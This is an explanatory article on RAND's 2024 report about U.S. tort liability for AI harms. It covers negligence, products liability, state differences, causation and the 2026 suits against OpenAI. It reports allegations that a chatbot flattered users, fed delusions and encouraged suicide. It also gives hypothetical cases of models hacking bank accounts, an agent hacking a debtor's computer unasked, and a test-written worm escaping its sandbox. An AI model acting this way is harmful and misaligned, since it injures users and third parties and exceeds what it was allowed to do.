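# RAND's 2024 report on U.S. tort liability for harms from AI systems

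## The report and the tort law it applies

*Liability for Harms from Artificial Intelligence Systems* is a report on how existing U.S. tort law would treat injuries caused by artificial intelligence (AI). Tort law is the part of civil law that lets injured people sue for compensation for wrongs other than breach of contract. Gregory Smith, Karlyn D. Stanley, Krystyna Marcinek, Paul Cormarie and Salil Gunashekar wrote the report for the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization in Santa Monica, California, which published it in November 2024. The United States had no comprehensive federal statute on AI at the time, so injured people had to rely on rules that state judges had developed in cases about cars, drugs and machinery.

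### A briefing paper for legislative staff

The report is number four in a RAND series on U.S. policy choices in light of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. The same five authors opened the series in August 2024 with *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* (2024). A second paper dealt with privacy law, as insideAI News reported in *RAND AI Governance Series* (2024).

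RAND's introduction to the series, *Risk-Based AI Regulation* (2024), describes short papers that are based on a rapid review of recent literature and should be most relevant to the staff of U.S. legislators. The papers explore options without making firm recommendations. In the first paper, Smith and colleagues wrote that the United States could require companies to give the U.S. government whatever they already report to the European Union, but they did not urge it to do so. Readers can expect the paper on liability to take the same approach, outlining open questions as they stood in late 2024 without forecasting verdicts.

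RAND published a longer report on a related subject in the same year, *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, by Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey. That 65-page report focuses on developers whose models cause large-scale harm or help someone else cause it.

On 19 November 2024 the regional news site FingerLakes1 published a staff item, *Navigating AI liability* (2024), that appears to summarize the RAND report. The item does not name the report it describes, and the only basis for the link is that its subject and date closely match RAND's. It lists five difficulties: what counts as reasonable care in a field with few settled safety standards, how to divide responsibility along a chain of companies, whether AI is a "product" at all, whether the First Amendment protects its output, and whether it is covered by Section 230, the federal shield for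 online services that carry other people's content.

### Who sues whom, and for what

In a hypothetical case, a developer in California trains an AI model. A company in Texas, the deployer, licenses the model and builds a home-repair assistant on it. Three users ask the assistant how to relight a gas boiler, and it gives them the steps in the wrong order. Gas collects and ignites, burning each user. One lives in California, one in Iowa and one in North Carolina.

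Each of them can bring a tort suit as plaintiff and choose whom to name as defendant. The deployer is the obvious target because it sold the service, but the developer trained the model and may well have more money. If the explosion had burned a neighbor, the neighbor could also have sued the user who relit the boiler. Defendants in such a suit commonly blame one another, which is easy to do when a chain of companies is involved.

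A plaintiff who wins usually receives money, called damages. Compensatory damages cover losses such as hospital bills, missed wages and pain. A court can add punitive damages if the defendant behaved especially badly, for example by hiding a known danger. It can also issue an injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it.

The three users will probably sue for negligence and products liability. To prove negligence, according to Super Lawyers' *Liability and Risk Management*, a plaintiff must show that the defendant had a duty to take reasonable precautions and breached it, and that the breach was the actual and proximate (roughly, the reasonably foreseeable) cause of an injury. In products liability, a plaintiff must show that the defendant sold a defective product and that the defect caused the injury. Most states do not also require proof that anyone was careless, so lawyers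 call this strict liability.

The two claims require different evidence. To prove negligence, the users have to find out which tests the companies' engineers ran and which warnings their managers dismissed. To prove a defect, they can start with the assistant and the bad instructions, if the court accepts such an assistant as a product.

### Why the answer depends on the state

Tort law in the United States is mainly state law, and judges make most of it as they decide cases. Legislatures can change it by statute, as an article in Lawfare explains, but until they do, the judges' rules apply to AI companies as they do to everyone else. The newsletter Hyperdimensional, in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, calls tort liability "an ambient legal phenomenon" for this reason. States may govern products liability by statute, case law or both, and their rules can differ a good deal, according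 to the law firm McCarter & English.

Some common ground comes from the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practicing lawyers and professors. Its Restatements summarize common-law rules in the form of a code, but they are not binding. A state's highest court may adopt all of a Restatement section, adopt part of it or ignore it, and courts have done all three with products liability. The Iowa Supreme Court adopted the 1998 Restatement on products liability in 2002. Under that version, a plaintiff who challenges a product's design must show that the seller could have used a reasonable alternative design, meaning a safer version that was practical to make. California's courts kept an older test alongside a newer one, so a plaintiff there can sometimes win by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. North Carolina's legislature ruled out strict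 liability in product cases by statute.

These differences matter a great deal to the burned users. The Iowan probably needs an expert witness to explain how the companies could have built the assistant to avoid the error, and what that would have cost. The Californian may be able to argue that people expect to follow boiler instructions without causing an explosion. But California judges allow this argument only where jurors know from everyday experience what to expect, and defendants will argue that nobody has such experience with a language model. The North Carolinian has to prove negligence or claim breach of warranty instead.

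Suppose also that each user skipped a leak check that the boiler's manual requires, and that each has losses of $500,000. If the jury in every state finds the companies negligent and puts 20 percent of the blame on the user, the users in California and Iowa each collect $400,000, because the court reduces the award by the user's share. The user in North Carolina ordinarily collects nothing, because the user's own carelessness contributed to the injury. If the users' share were 60 percent, the user in California would collect $200,000, but the user in Iowa would collect nothing, because Iowa bars recovery by a plaintiff who bears more of the blame than all the defendants together.

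The North Carolinian could sue in California, where the developer is based, but the court there might still apply North Carolina law. Every state has choice-of-law rules for disputes that involve more than one state, and these rules differ. North Carolina courts generally apply the law of the place of injury. Iowa courts apply the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. California courts apply the law of the state whose policies would suffer more if its law were not applied. In 2010 the California Supreme Court used that method to apply Oklahoma law to a man's exposure to asbestos in Oklahoma, although he had long since moved to California. Suing in federal court would not avoid the problem, because a federal judge in such a case follows the choice-of-law rules of the state where the court sits. The American Law Institute's summer newsletter, *The ALI Reporter*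 (2026), lists a new Restatement on conflict of laws among the institute's current projects.

A jury of up to twelve people with no special training decides whether a company's testing was reasonable and how much to award for a burned hand. Juries usually give no reasons, and their verdicts set no precedent. Even two users in the same state, with the same burns and the same lawyer, could be awarded very different sums. Judges can throw out a verdict that no reasonable jury could reach, but the range of reasonable verdicts is wide when the technology is new and neither side can point to an accepted practice.

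### Nine states against OpenAI

The suits that state attorneys general brought against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in 2026 illustrate this patchwork, though here the plaintiffs are governments. Florida was the first to sue, filing against the company and its chief executive on 1 June, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). The state combined tort claims, for products liability and negligence, with a consumer-protection claim for deceptive and unfair trade practices. It asked for civil penalties and a court order that would, among other changes, stop OpenAI from collecting certain data from children under 13 without a parent's consent. Eleven days later, New York's attorney general subpoenaed the company for a coalition of 42 states, as Harvey reported in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (2026).

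On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued OpenAI, each in a court of their own state. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found long identical passages in the eight complaints, which the same outside lawyers helped to bring. The main charge is deception, a standard subject of consumer-protection law. The states allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, especially to parents, about products that were harmful. A second charge concerns the collection of children's data, and some of these claims, including Montana's, rest on state privacy law. Iowa adds a count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer without step-by-step direction.

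A state might prefer a deception claim to a tort claim partly because a consumer-protection statute typically lets it act as enforcer without tracing a particular person's injury to a particular failure of care. Among the injuries described in the complaints, Bernard and Hendrix mention encouragement of violence and suicide, dangerous medical advice and the feeding of delusions. Those incidents can serve as evidence in a deception case that the company's assurances were false, but in a tort case each would need its own proof of causation. Civil penalties also normally go to the state, while tort damages go to the victim. A win for Arizona on deception would therefore leave open most of the questions Smith and colleagues wrote about. Florida's negligence and products claims bear more directly on them.

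Private plaintiffs are also bringing tort claims. On the day of the eight state filings, the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed four suits in San Francisco on behalf of individuals, after a dozen earlier ones in California. California has a procedure for bringing such cases before one judge, and many of the earlier suits are in a coordinated proceeding. No comparable procedure combines cases from the courts of different states. Bernard and Hendrix expect many of the same claims to proceed in parallel in nine state courts, and those courts are not required to agree.

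### Could Congress impose one rule?

Congress could end much of this variation through preemption. Under the Constitution, a valid federal statute overrides state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also specify which state rules a statute displaces. A federal law can set a ceiling, which bars states from requiring more than the federal rule does, or a floor, which sets a minimum and lets states require more. In an example of a ceiling, the Supreme Court held in 2008 that federal approval of a high-risk medical device blocked a patient's state-law claims about its safety.

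The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, belongs to the second kind. It would make developers liable for defective design, among other failings. The law firm Leake & Andersson explains in *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* that the bill would displace state law only where the two conflict, and would let states keep or enact stronger protections consistent with its principles. The burned user in North Carolina would gain a federal claim that state law there does not offer. Developers would still lack a single rule to plan around, because California could still impose stricter rules.

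The FingerLakes1 item is the closest record of the RAND authors' view on this question, if it does describe their report. *Navigating AI liability* says federal policymakers could set uniform liability standards, but would have to weigh national consistency against the fact that the technology keeps changing. State-by-state development lets courts respond to local needs but risks inconsistent standards for developers and deployers. Like the rest of the series, the paper presents an option along with its drawbacks.

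One argument for uniform tort law is that a developer releases the same model in every state and cannot sensibly train fifty versions, so the strictest state may end up setting the standard for all of them without the others having a say. Victims also have reason to want uniformity, because people with identical injuries can get different results in different states. Brookings' *Products liability law as a way to address AI harms* argues for consistency across states. Congress could provide it, but state courts can also converge by borrowing from one another.

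A single national rule risks fixing the wrong standard early. If a state court misjudges what reasonable testing looks like in 2026, the damage is limited to one state and other courts can learn from the mistake, but Congress amends its statutes slowly. Congress might also set a ceiling on liability with very little underneath it, which would give companies certainty and leave injured people with no claim. The disagreement is perhaps less about uniformity than about what kind of rule to adopt. Developers who ask for one national rule usually want a ceiling, while the senators behind the AI LEAD Act want a floor, and each side would probably prefer the patchwork of state laws to the other's version.

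For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), RAND questioned 24 U.S. specialists over three rounds in January and February 2025. The panel rated the chance of comprehensive federal measures within five to ten years as low, and grew more skeptical about the feasibility of most approaches with each round. The panel was small, and the questions concerned catastrophic harms rather than ordinary injuries. Since then, several senators have made a bipartisan push for civil and criminal liability for misuse of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

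### The American Law Institute's project

State courts could also develop common rules themselves, though more slowly. In October 2024, a month before the RAND report came out, the American Law Institute's governing council approved a project on civil liability for AI. The project will produce Principles rather than a Restatement because courts had not yet decided enough cases to restate, according to Mark Geistfeld of New York University, one of the two law professors in charge of the drafting. His explanation is in the announcement reproduced in The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. Principles recommend what judges and legislators should do where there is little case law. Courts can adopt or reject them, as with a Restatement.

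The other drafter, Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale, is an author of RAND's companion report. The American Law Institute's page for *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* also lists, among many participants, a RAND researcher, several sitting judges, lawyers who represent injured people, and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. A text that such a group can agree on would carry weight with state judges, but it may also be cautious.

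The project covers bodily injury and property damage. It leaves out privacy, defamation and copyright, which have their own doctrines. The boiler explosions are clearly within its scope, but it excludes the attorneys general's claims about children's data. It also seems to exclude purely financial losses from the bad tax advice mentioned in the October complaints. Ramakrishnan goes further in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, where he argues that courts should extend negligence to some economic and emotional injuries when a model's behavior is closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing.

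Two years on, the Institute has not finished the project, so the judges in the nine state cases against OpenAI will have to work without its final volume. It scheduled an online meeting on 26 June 2026 for the project's advisers and interested members to discuss a draft. In early December it still listed the project as current, and the drafts were open only to members and participants. Mondaq's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus*, a write-up of a podcast interview with Geistfeld, suggests that the preliminary drafts already influence legal and academic discussion, and that courts will probably face these questions long before the final volume appears.

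## Negligence: the duty of care and the weight of industry practice

All three burned users can sue for negligence, regardless of how their states treat products liability. They could still do so if a court ruled that an AI assistant is a service, because negligence rules generally govern harm from intangible services, as Fathom's *Do AI Developers Have a Duty to Keep* notes. The FingerLakes1 list of difficulties includes defining reasonable care for AI, and it probably reflects the view of Smith and colleagues.

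RAND's companion report is more definite. In it, Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey conclude that developers already owe a general duty of reasonable care, and that those that neglect rigorous testing and safeguards face considerable exposure to liability. The blog post *AI Liability* (2024) reproduces these key findings.

### A duty to strangers

A company owes a duty of care to everyone whose person or property its activities foreseeably put at risk, according to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024). The duty does not depend on a contract or on who used the model. In one of the paper's examples, researchers test whether a model can write a computer worm, and the worm it writes escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. The owners of those machines could sue even if they had never heard of the model.

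Suzanne Adams was one such stranger. Her son, a ChatGPT user, killed her and then himself in August 2025. One of the resulting lawsuits alleges that the chatbot confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the bank acting as executor of her estate sued OpenAI in San Francisco. OpenAI disputes how far the duty extends when a user commits a crime. In a suit over a 2025 university shooting, it denies that it had any duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

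Courts recognize a much narrower duty of care when there is no bodily injury or property damage. In 2019 the California Supreme Court held that businesses near a leaking gas field could not recover the income they lost when residents moved out, because the leak had not injured the owners or damaged their property. Most exceptions are for people who have a special relationship with the defendant, such as an accountant's client. A user who lost $40,000 by following a chatbot's tax advice would have to qualify for an exception to recover the money in a negligence suit.

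The duty of care is also limited for emotional harm. In 1989 the same court rejected the claim of a mother who reached the scene just after a car hit her child, because she had not witnessed the accident. Similar rules may limit the claims of some people now suing OpenAI. Tech Justice Law (2026) says that two of its clients, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, developed psychosis after months of manipulation by ChatGPT. If a court classifies that as emotional harm, they will probably need an additional basis for the duty, such as OpenAI having taken on some responsibility for their mental state.

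California's highest court also limited the duty of care in 2026, when it held that drugmakers need not hurry an allegedly safer alternative to market. *How Calif. Ruling Defines Drug Cos.' R&D Responsibilities*, a Law360 article by King & Spalding lawyers, calls the ruling a win for the industry but not blanket immunity. An AI developer might cite the ruling if a plaintiff complains that the developer had not released a safer model. The ruling would help less against a complaint that the model on sale was carelessly made.

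### Weighing a precaution against the harm

If there was a duty, the plaintiff must show that the developer breached it. The best-known test comes from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor with nobody aboard. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Leaving the precaution out is careless if

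B < P × L

Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so P is best read as the drop in probability that the precaution would bring.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer can run a $2 million test before releasing a model. The test would reduce the chance of the model causing $5 billion of harm from 0.2 percent to 0.1 percent, lowering the expected loss from $10 million to $5 million. Skipping it would be careless, because the developer would save $2 million by exposing other people to an extra $5 million of expected loss. A second $2 million test would cut the chance from 0.1 to 0.08 percent, preventing only $1 million of expected loss. The developer can reasonably skip that test, and if the disaster then happens, its victims cannot win by pointing to the omission.

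P is usually a guess. The original test is worth its cost if it lowers the probability by more than 0.04 percentage points, and nobody can measure the chance of an unprecedented disaster that precisely. Judges rarely give juries the formula. They ask what a reasonably careful person would have done, and jurors weigh the factors listed in AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*: the foreseeable risks, the gravity of the potential harm and the burden of adequate safeguards.

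*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that scholars dispute the formula, and gives the example of an AI agent that helps to cure cancer but does minor harm in the process. The usual approach is to count such benefits under B. For example, a filter that blocked every question about boilers would have prevented the three users' burns at almost no engineering cost, but left many other people in cold houses without help.

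The reasonable person standard holds a developer to the care of an expert. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes a "reasonable AI developer" standard, which would require a company to show the care of a prudent specialist. It adds that courts already admit a company's internal safety reports and risk analyses as evidence of what the company knew. Much of the evidence about the probability of harm (P) and its severity (L) will therefore come from the defendant's own files.

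According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), the law professor Mihailis Diamantis would call an AI system reasonable if it causes less harm at a task than the weighted average for all the people and machines that do it, regardless of the precautions its developer took. If that average were four burns per 100,000 answers about boilers, an assistant that caused three would pass. Nobody would have to explain how the model works, and the standard would tighten as machines improved. But a user who got burned would lose even if the developer had failed to take a hundred-dollar precaution that would have prevented the error, which is plainly careless under Hand's formula.

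### What other companies do

Jurors can seldom estimate probabilities, so lawyers show them what comparable companies did. If many developers take a precaution, courts will typically regard its absence as strong evidence of negligence, according to the companion report. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its failures, is an obvious example of such a precaution. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey also mention tests for dangerous capabilities, monitoring of how customers use a hosted model, and strong security for a model's weights (the trained parameters that determine how it behaves). A developer can omit a common precaution if it substitutes something comparably rigorous.

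In a negligence case, following industry custom helps a defendant less than departing from it hurts. In the 1932 case *The T.J. Hooper*, two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio, so the captains missed the forecasts that would have sent them to shelter. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable anyway, reasoning that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a cheap and useful device. *Operational Agency* extends the principle to software, where a missing safety mechanism can itself be evidence of poor care. If every AI company released models after a week of testing, a jury could still find that a week was too short.

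Courts give more weight to customary practice when the defendant is a doctor. In most states, a doctor who follows accepted medical practice has met the standard of care, even if a jury would have preferred something safer. AI developers might want the same rule, but they have no licensing boards and no long-established professional practice for courts to defer to.

These rules can turn a voluntary standard into something close to an obligation. A company can legally ignore an industry body's document, but after an accident the plaintiff's expert can show it to the jury and ask why the company did less. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, a future standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, could become accepted practice in this way, and developers who followed it could use it in their defense. Safety-minded companies can therefore raise their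 rivals' legal risk by publishing their methods and getting industry bodies to adopt them, as the companion report recommends.

This indirect route matters because specialists have little faith in the direct ones. The RAND survey by Romanosky and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts can revise their ratings from one round to the next. Voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks ranked as the two most promising of its 11 categories of legal and policy measures. Mandatory standards and mandatory audits were among the least promising. The endorsement was lukewarm, since the experts doubted both the desirability and the feasibility of most categories.

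A young industry may have no established custom. If two developers test for dangerous capabilities for a month, two for a week and one not at all, each side will call an expert who describes industry practice differently. The jury must then weigh the risks against the burden of precautions, though the plaintiff can show that a month of testing is practicable because two competitors do it. The jury has to judge a model released in 2024 by what a careful developer could have known and done that year, and courts generally exclude a defendant's later fix as proof of earlier negligence. A company's own published safety policy is usually admissible, but breaking it does not automatically amount to negligence, because such a rule would give companies a legal reason to promise nothing.

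### The suits in California

The largest group of cases about these questions is in San Francisco. On 3 February 2026, a judge there coordinated twelve suits from four counties as proceeding No. 5431 (San Francisco Superior Court, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). OpenAI supported coordination. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, and the bank representing the Adams estate opposed it. By 1 December, 33 suits were before Judge Ethan Schulman (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026).

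Some of the alleged breaches happened before release. The plaintiffs' lawyers allege in the memorandum requesting coordination that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT without reasonable safety testing or guardrails and did not warn users of the risks. They also object to its design choices: a memory that stores intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, flattery that affirms whatever the user feels, and a tendency to prolong conversations. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) adds the allegation that the company rushed to market without adequately testing how this flattery would affect users' mental health.

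Other alleged breaches concern what the chatbot did during a crisis. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, asked ChatGPT in March 2026 whether he should kill himself. His father's suit alleges that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services, and that in April it helped him schedule posts to appear after his death. The plaintiffs are specific about which precautions were missing. OpenAI could reply that cutting off a distressed teenager could also be dangerous, or that automatic calls to the police would produce many false alarms. Those would be arguments about B, the burden of taking the precaution, and answering them will take expert evidence and probably the company's own test results.

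The February order halted challenges to the complaints until a trial judge took over. As of early December 2026, no judge appears to have ruled on breach in the coordinated cases. In the nearest precedent, a federal judge in Florida in 2025 let a mother's negligence claim proceed against Character Technologies, a companion chatbot company. The judge had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true, so the decision does not settle whether the company was careless.

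### Weil's objection and Ramakrishnan's answer

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, doubts that negligence can do much about the most serious risks. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil argues that plaintiffs must identify a reasonable course of action that would have prevented the injury, which will usually be extremely hard. Under current law, they cannot meet this requirement by arguing that the company should not have built the system at all. Some support for Weil's view comes from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote in 2025, as quoted by National Law Review, that nobody knows at a precise level why a generative model chooses one word over another. If developers cannot explain what went wrong, a plaintiff's expert may struggle to identify what would have prevented it.

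Weil's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* would therefore apply strict liability to the development of frontier AI, as the law already does to abnormally dangerous activities. LawAI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) describes these as unusual activities that carry a high risk of harm even when people take reasonable care. For example, a person who blasts with dynamite must pay for a neighbor's injuries however careful the blasting was.

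Negligence and strict liability differ most in who bears the risk that remains after a developer has been careful. In the illustration above, the $2 million test leaves a 0.1 percent chance of a $5 billion loss, which is an expected loss of $5 million. Victims bear that loss under negligence, while strict liability shifts it to the developer. The developer then has a reason to look for precautions no court would have thought of, and to consider whether the model is worth releasing.

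Ramakrishnan objects that this last calculation can go wrong. Suppose the developer expects to earn $4 million from releasing the model. If strict liability turned that into an expected loss of $1 million, the developer would not release it, even if it would bring other people $50 million of benefits that the developer cannot charge for. Negligence is more sensitive to such benefits, and it is flexible enough for a technology with uses as different as writing software and giving medical advice. But Ramakrishnan defends negligence only with qualifications, and wants courts to change the doctrine in ways that concede part of Weil's point.

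The main change is a malfunction doctrine, borrowed from products liability. If a new car's brakes fail on the first drive, the buyer does not have to identify the faulty part. Under Ramakrishnan's version, a plaintiff could reach the jury without further evidence of breach if a model did something closely analogous to an intentional tort or a crime, or clearly fell short of legitimate expectations of safety. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a user who tells a model to make money, and the model hacks into bank accounts to do it. The owner of an emptied account would not have to identify the test the developer should have run. Because the loss is purely financial, the owner would also need the wider duty of care that Ramakrishnan proposes for such losses.

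Negligence law already has a similar rule, *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a jury infer carelessness from an accident that does not ordinarily happen without it, such as a barrel falling out of a warehouse window. Language models go wrong even when their developers are careful, so the inference is weaker for them. The malfunction doctrine has the same weakness. A jury that sees a dreadful outcome and no other evidence of breach may make the company pay anyway, which is in effect strict liability.

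Weil's objection looks overstated for chatbots, because the plaintiffs in California have had no trouble listing precautions. It is much stronger for new kinds of failure, for which no such list exists. But Weil's remedy would probably require legislation. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that courts hesitate to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities and typically decline to hold manufacturers strictly liable under this doctrine once a dangerous object has left their control.

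### When the harm is bigger than the company

Neither rule works well against a company that cannot pay for the harm it causes. Suppose the developer in the illustration has $1.5 billion in assets and no insurance. A $5 billion disaster would cost it only $1.5 billion. Under strict liability, the test would reduce its expected payout from $3 million to $1.5 million. That saving is less than the test's $2 million price, so the company would do better to skip the test.

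Negligence works better here because a developer that runs the test has taken reasonable care and owes nothing, so it avoids the whole $3 million. This assumes that courts reliably recognize the test as sufficient, and the incentive to test disappears once the company's assets fall below $1 billion. Weil would add punitive damages, so that a company pays extra for a smaller accident that could have been a catastrophe, but this helps only if the smaller accident comes first.

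Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that tort law should supplement regulation but cannot replace it. Ramakrishnan agrees and raises a problem that no liability rule can solve. A developer that investigates a new risk creates evidence for future plaintiffs, so the threat of lawsuits discourages it from looking. Incentives to find and disclose risks, which the RAND panel also favored, would have to overcome this reluctance.

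One response is to protect AI companies from lawsuits if they accept outside scrutiny. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball, who writes the Hyperdimensional newsletter, proposes that private bodies under government oversight certify developers that volunteer. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse of a model. ARI's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) considers a similar trade, immunity for companies that accept third-party audits and transparency. RAND's *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists safe harbors among six tools that a discussion panel proposed.

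Under a safe harbor, a certified company would know in advance what it had to do, and could investigate risks with less fear that its own records would be used against it. But compliance would also be a complete defense to the claims the safe harbor covers. Courts normally treat compliance with regulations as necessary but not sufficient to show reasonable care, so a jury can still find that the rules were out of date. If a certifier were slow to require a new precaution, the safe harbor would protect every company it had certified, and injured people would have nobody to sue for the delay.

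## Causation, misuse by third parties and modified open-weight models

A plaintiff who proves that a company was careless must still show that the carelessness caused the injury, which is harder when several companies shaped the system. The FingerLakes1 item, which appears to summarize the report by Smith and colleagues, lists dividing responsibility among such companies as one of five difficulties. In the boiler case, the developer chose the training data and safety tests, while the deployer wrote the assistant's instructions and decided which repair manuals it could consult. Either company could have caused the error, and each has reason to blame the other.

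### Would the harm have happened anyway?

Courts usually test factual causation by asking what would have happened if the defendant had taken reasonable care, not what would have happened without AI. Suppose the companies should have installed a filter that sent boiler questions to the manufacturer's manual. The missing filter caused the burns if the user in California would have followed the manual, but not if the user would have turned to a search engine and found a video with the same mistake. The skipped leak check does not rule out causation, because an injury can have more than one cause.

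The search-engine argument is strongest when a model only repeats public facts, and weaker when the model does something a list of links cannot, such as fitting advice to one person's situation or encouraging that person for months.

The plaintiff has to show a more than 50 percent chance that care would have prevented the injury. In 1984 the Florida Supreme Court rejected a widow's claim against a hospital that had neglected her husband in its emergency room, because her expert could not say that he would probably have survived with proper treatment. The rule can produce odd results: if a safeguard would have saved 40 of 100 victims and nobody can tell which 40, none of them recovers anything, but if it would have saved 60, all 100 can recover in full. Some states let patients collect damages for a lost chance of recovery, but courts have mostly confined that exception to medicine.

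### Proving what the model did

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, and its developer may have replaced it by the time of the trial. Nobody can fully explain why it gave a particular answer. The user may have a transcript, but the companies hold the test results, the hidden instructions and the records of what their monitoring systems detected.

An expert can fill part of the gap without explaining the model's inner workings. Suppose the expert asks the original model the boiler question 1,000 times and gets the wrong order 30 times, but only 6 times with the filter in place. The filter would have prevented 24 of every 30 errors, so there is an 80 percent chance it would have prevented the error that burned this user. Any precaution that cuts the error rate by more than half passes the 50 percent mark. Courts have accepted similar reasoning about toxic chemicals,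 though often with reservations about applying group statistics to one person. The defendant will argue that the test did not reproduce the real conversation, and a judge can exclude an expert whose method is unreliable.

The expert needs the right version of the model, which the plaintiff can demand in discovery, when each side must hand over relevant evidence. The plaintiff would naturally also request conversation logs, system instructions and internal incident reports. A company that expects a lawsuit must preserve this evidence. If the company destroys it, a judge can impose penalties, in some cases by telling the jury to assume that the evidence was damaging.

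Shared liability helps when a plaintiff can prove that several companies contributed but one of them cannot pay. Suppose the jury assigns 20 percent of the fault for the boiler accident to the user, 30 percent to the developer and 50 percent to the deployer, which is bankrupt. The user lost $300,000 in medical bills and wages and is awarded $200,000 for pain, before any reduction for fault. On a negligence claim in California, the developer owes $240,000 for the financial loss, which is everything except the user's share, and $60,000 for pain, which is 30 percent of that amount. In Iowa it owes only 30 percent of the $500,000 total, or $150,000, because a defendant with less than half of the fault does not have to cover anyone else's share.

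Sometimes the plaintiff cannot identify the model that caused the harm. *Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) considers whether existing tort doctrines, including market share liability, can handle AI. California's highest court created market share liability in 1980 for women whose mothers had taken a harmful drug that many companies made to the same formula. Each manufacturer paid in proportion to its share of the market. The doctrine fits AI poorly because models differ in their safeguards and abilities, and a company whose model had strong safeguards would pay for harm that the model might never have caused. Many states reject the doctrine even for drugs.

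### Autonomous systems and AB 316

Proximate cause limits liability to the kinds of harm that made the conduct careless. Giving a user wrong boiler instructions is careless because the boiler could explode. If the user had instead dropped the phone while reading them and broken a toe, the companies would not be liable for that injury.

A developer might argue that an AI agent's own decision broke the chain of causation between the developer's conduct and the harm. Suppose a user asks an agent to recover an unpaid debt and the agent, without being told to, hacks into the debtor's computer. The developer could say that neither it nor the user chose the hack. Since 1 January 2026, a California statute, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from asserting that it caused the harm autonomously.

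AB 316 does not make the developer automatically liable. The debtor still has to prove the rest of the claim, and the developer can still dispute causation, argue that the hack was unforeseeable or point to someone else's fault. The statute also does little for victims of a deliberate crime, because the defendant in those cases blames a human being.

### When someone else commits the crime

A third party's deliberate crime often ends an earlier actor's responsibility, but not when the risk of that crime was the reason the earlier actor had to take care. For example, a landlord who doesn't fix a broken lock on an apartment building in a neighborhood with frequent burglaries may have to compensate a tenant attacked by an intruder.

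Sellers can also be liable for supplying a dangerous object to someone likely to misuse it, which lawyers call negligent entrustment. In 1997 the Florida Supreme Court allowed such a claim against Kmart, which had sold a rifle to a visibly drunk man who then shot his former girlfriend. With a chatbot, the warning signs may be in a log that no employee has read. Courts will have to decide whether information that only a machine has processed counts as something the company knew or should have known.

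A duty to warn is harder to establish. People generally have no duty to protect others from a third party's crime unless they have a special relationship with the victim or the criminal. California's highest court found such a relationship in 1976 between a therapist and a patient who had threatened to kill a woman. A Florida appeals court refused to follow that decision in 1991. A Florida plaintiff who compares a chatbot company to a therapist therefore has a weak argument, and may do better to argue that the company helped create the danger.

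*AI Liability*, RAND's companion report, finds that developers face significant exposure when others misuse their models, but that the outcome is uncertain and states may differ markedly. Gun litigation shows how far states can diverge. In 2001, New York's highest court held that handgun makers did not owe people shot by criminals with illegally obtained guns a duty of care in marketing. A year later, Ohio's highest court let Cincinnati sue gun makers for negligence.

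Much depends on whether the misuse was foreseeable. A plaintiff has to show only that the company could have predicted the general kind of harm, not the particular criminal, date or place. Developers' many published warnings about misuse of their own models are good evidence for plaintiffs. The defense can answer that a warning about biological weapons does not make a shooting by a lonely student foreseeable, and that nothing quite like it had happened before. The second argument weakens with each new incident. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a stalking suit as part of a cluster of cases about whether the chatbot inflames real-world violence, though a 2026 lawsuit does not prove what OpenAI should have foreseen in 2025.

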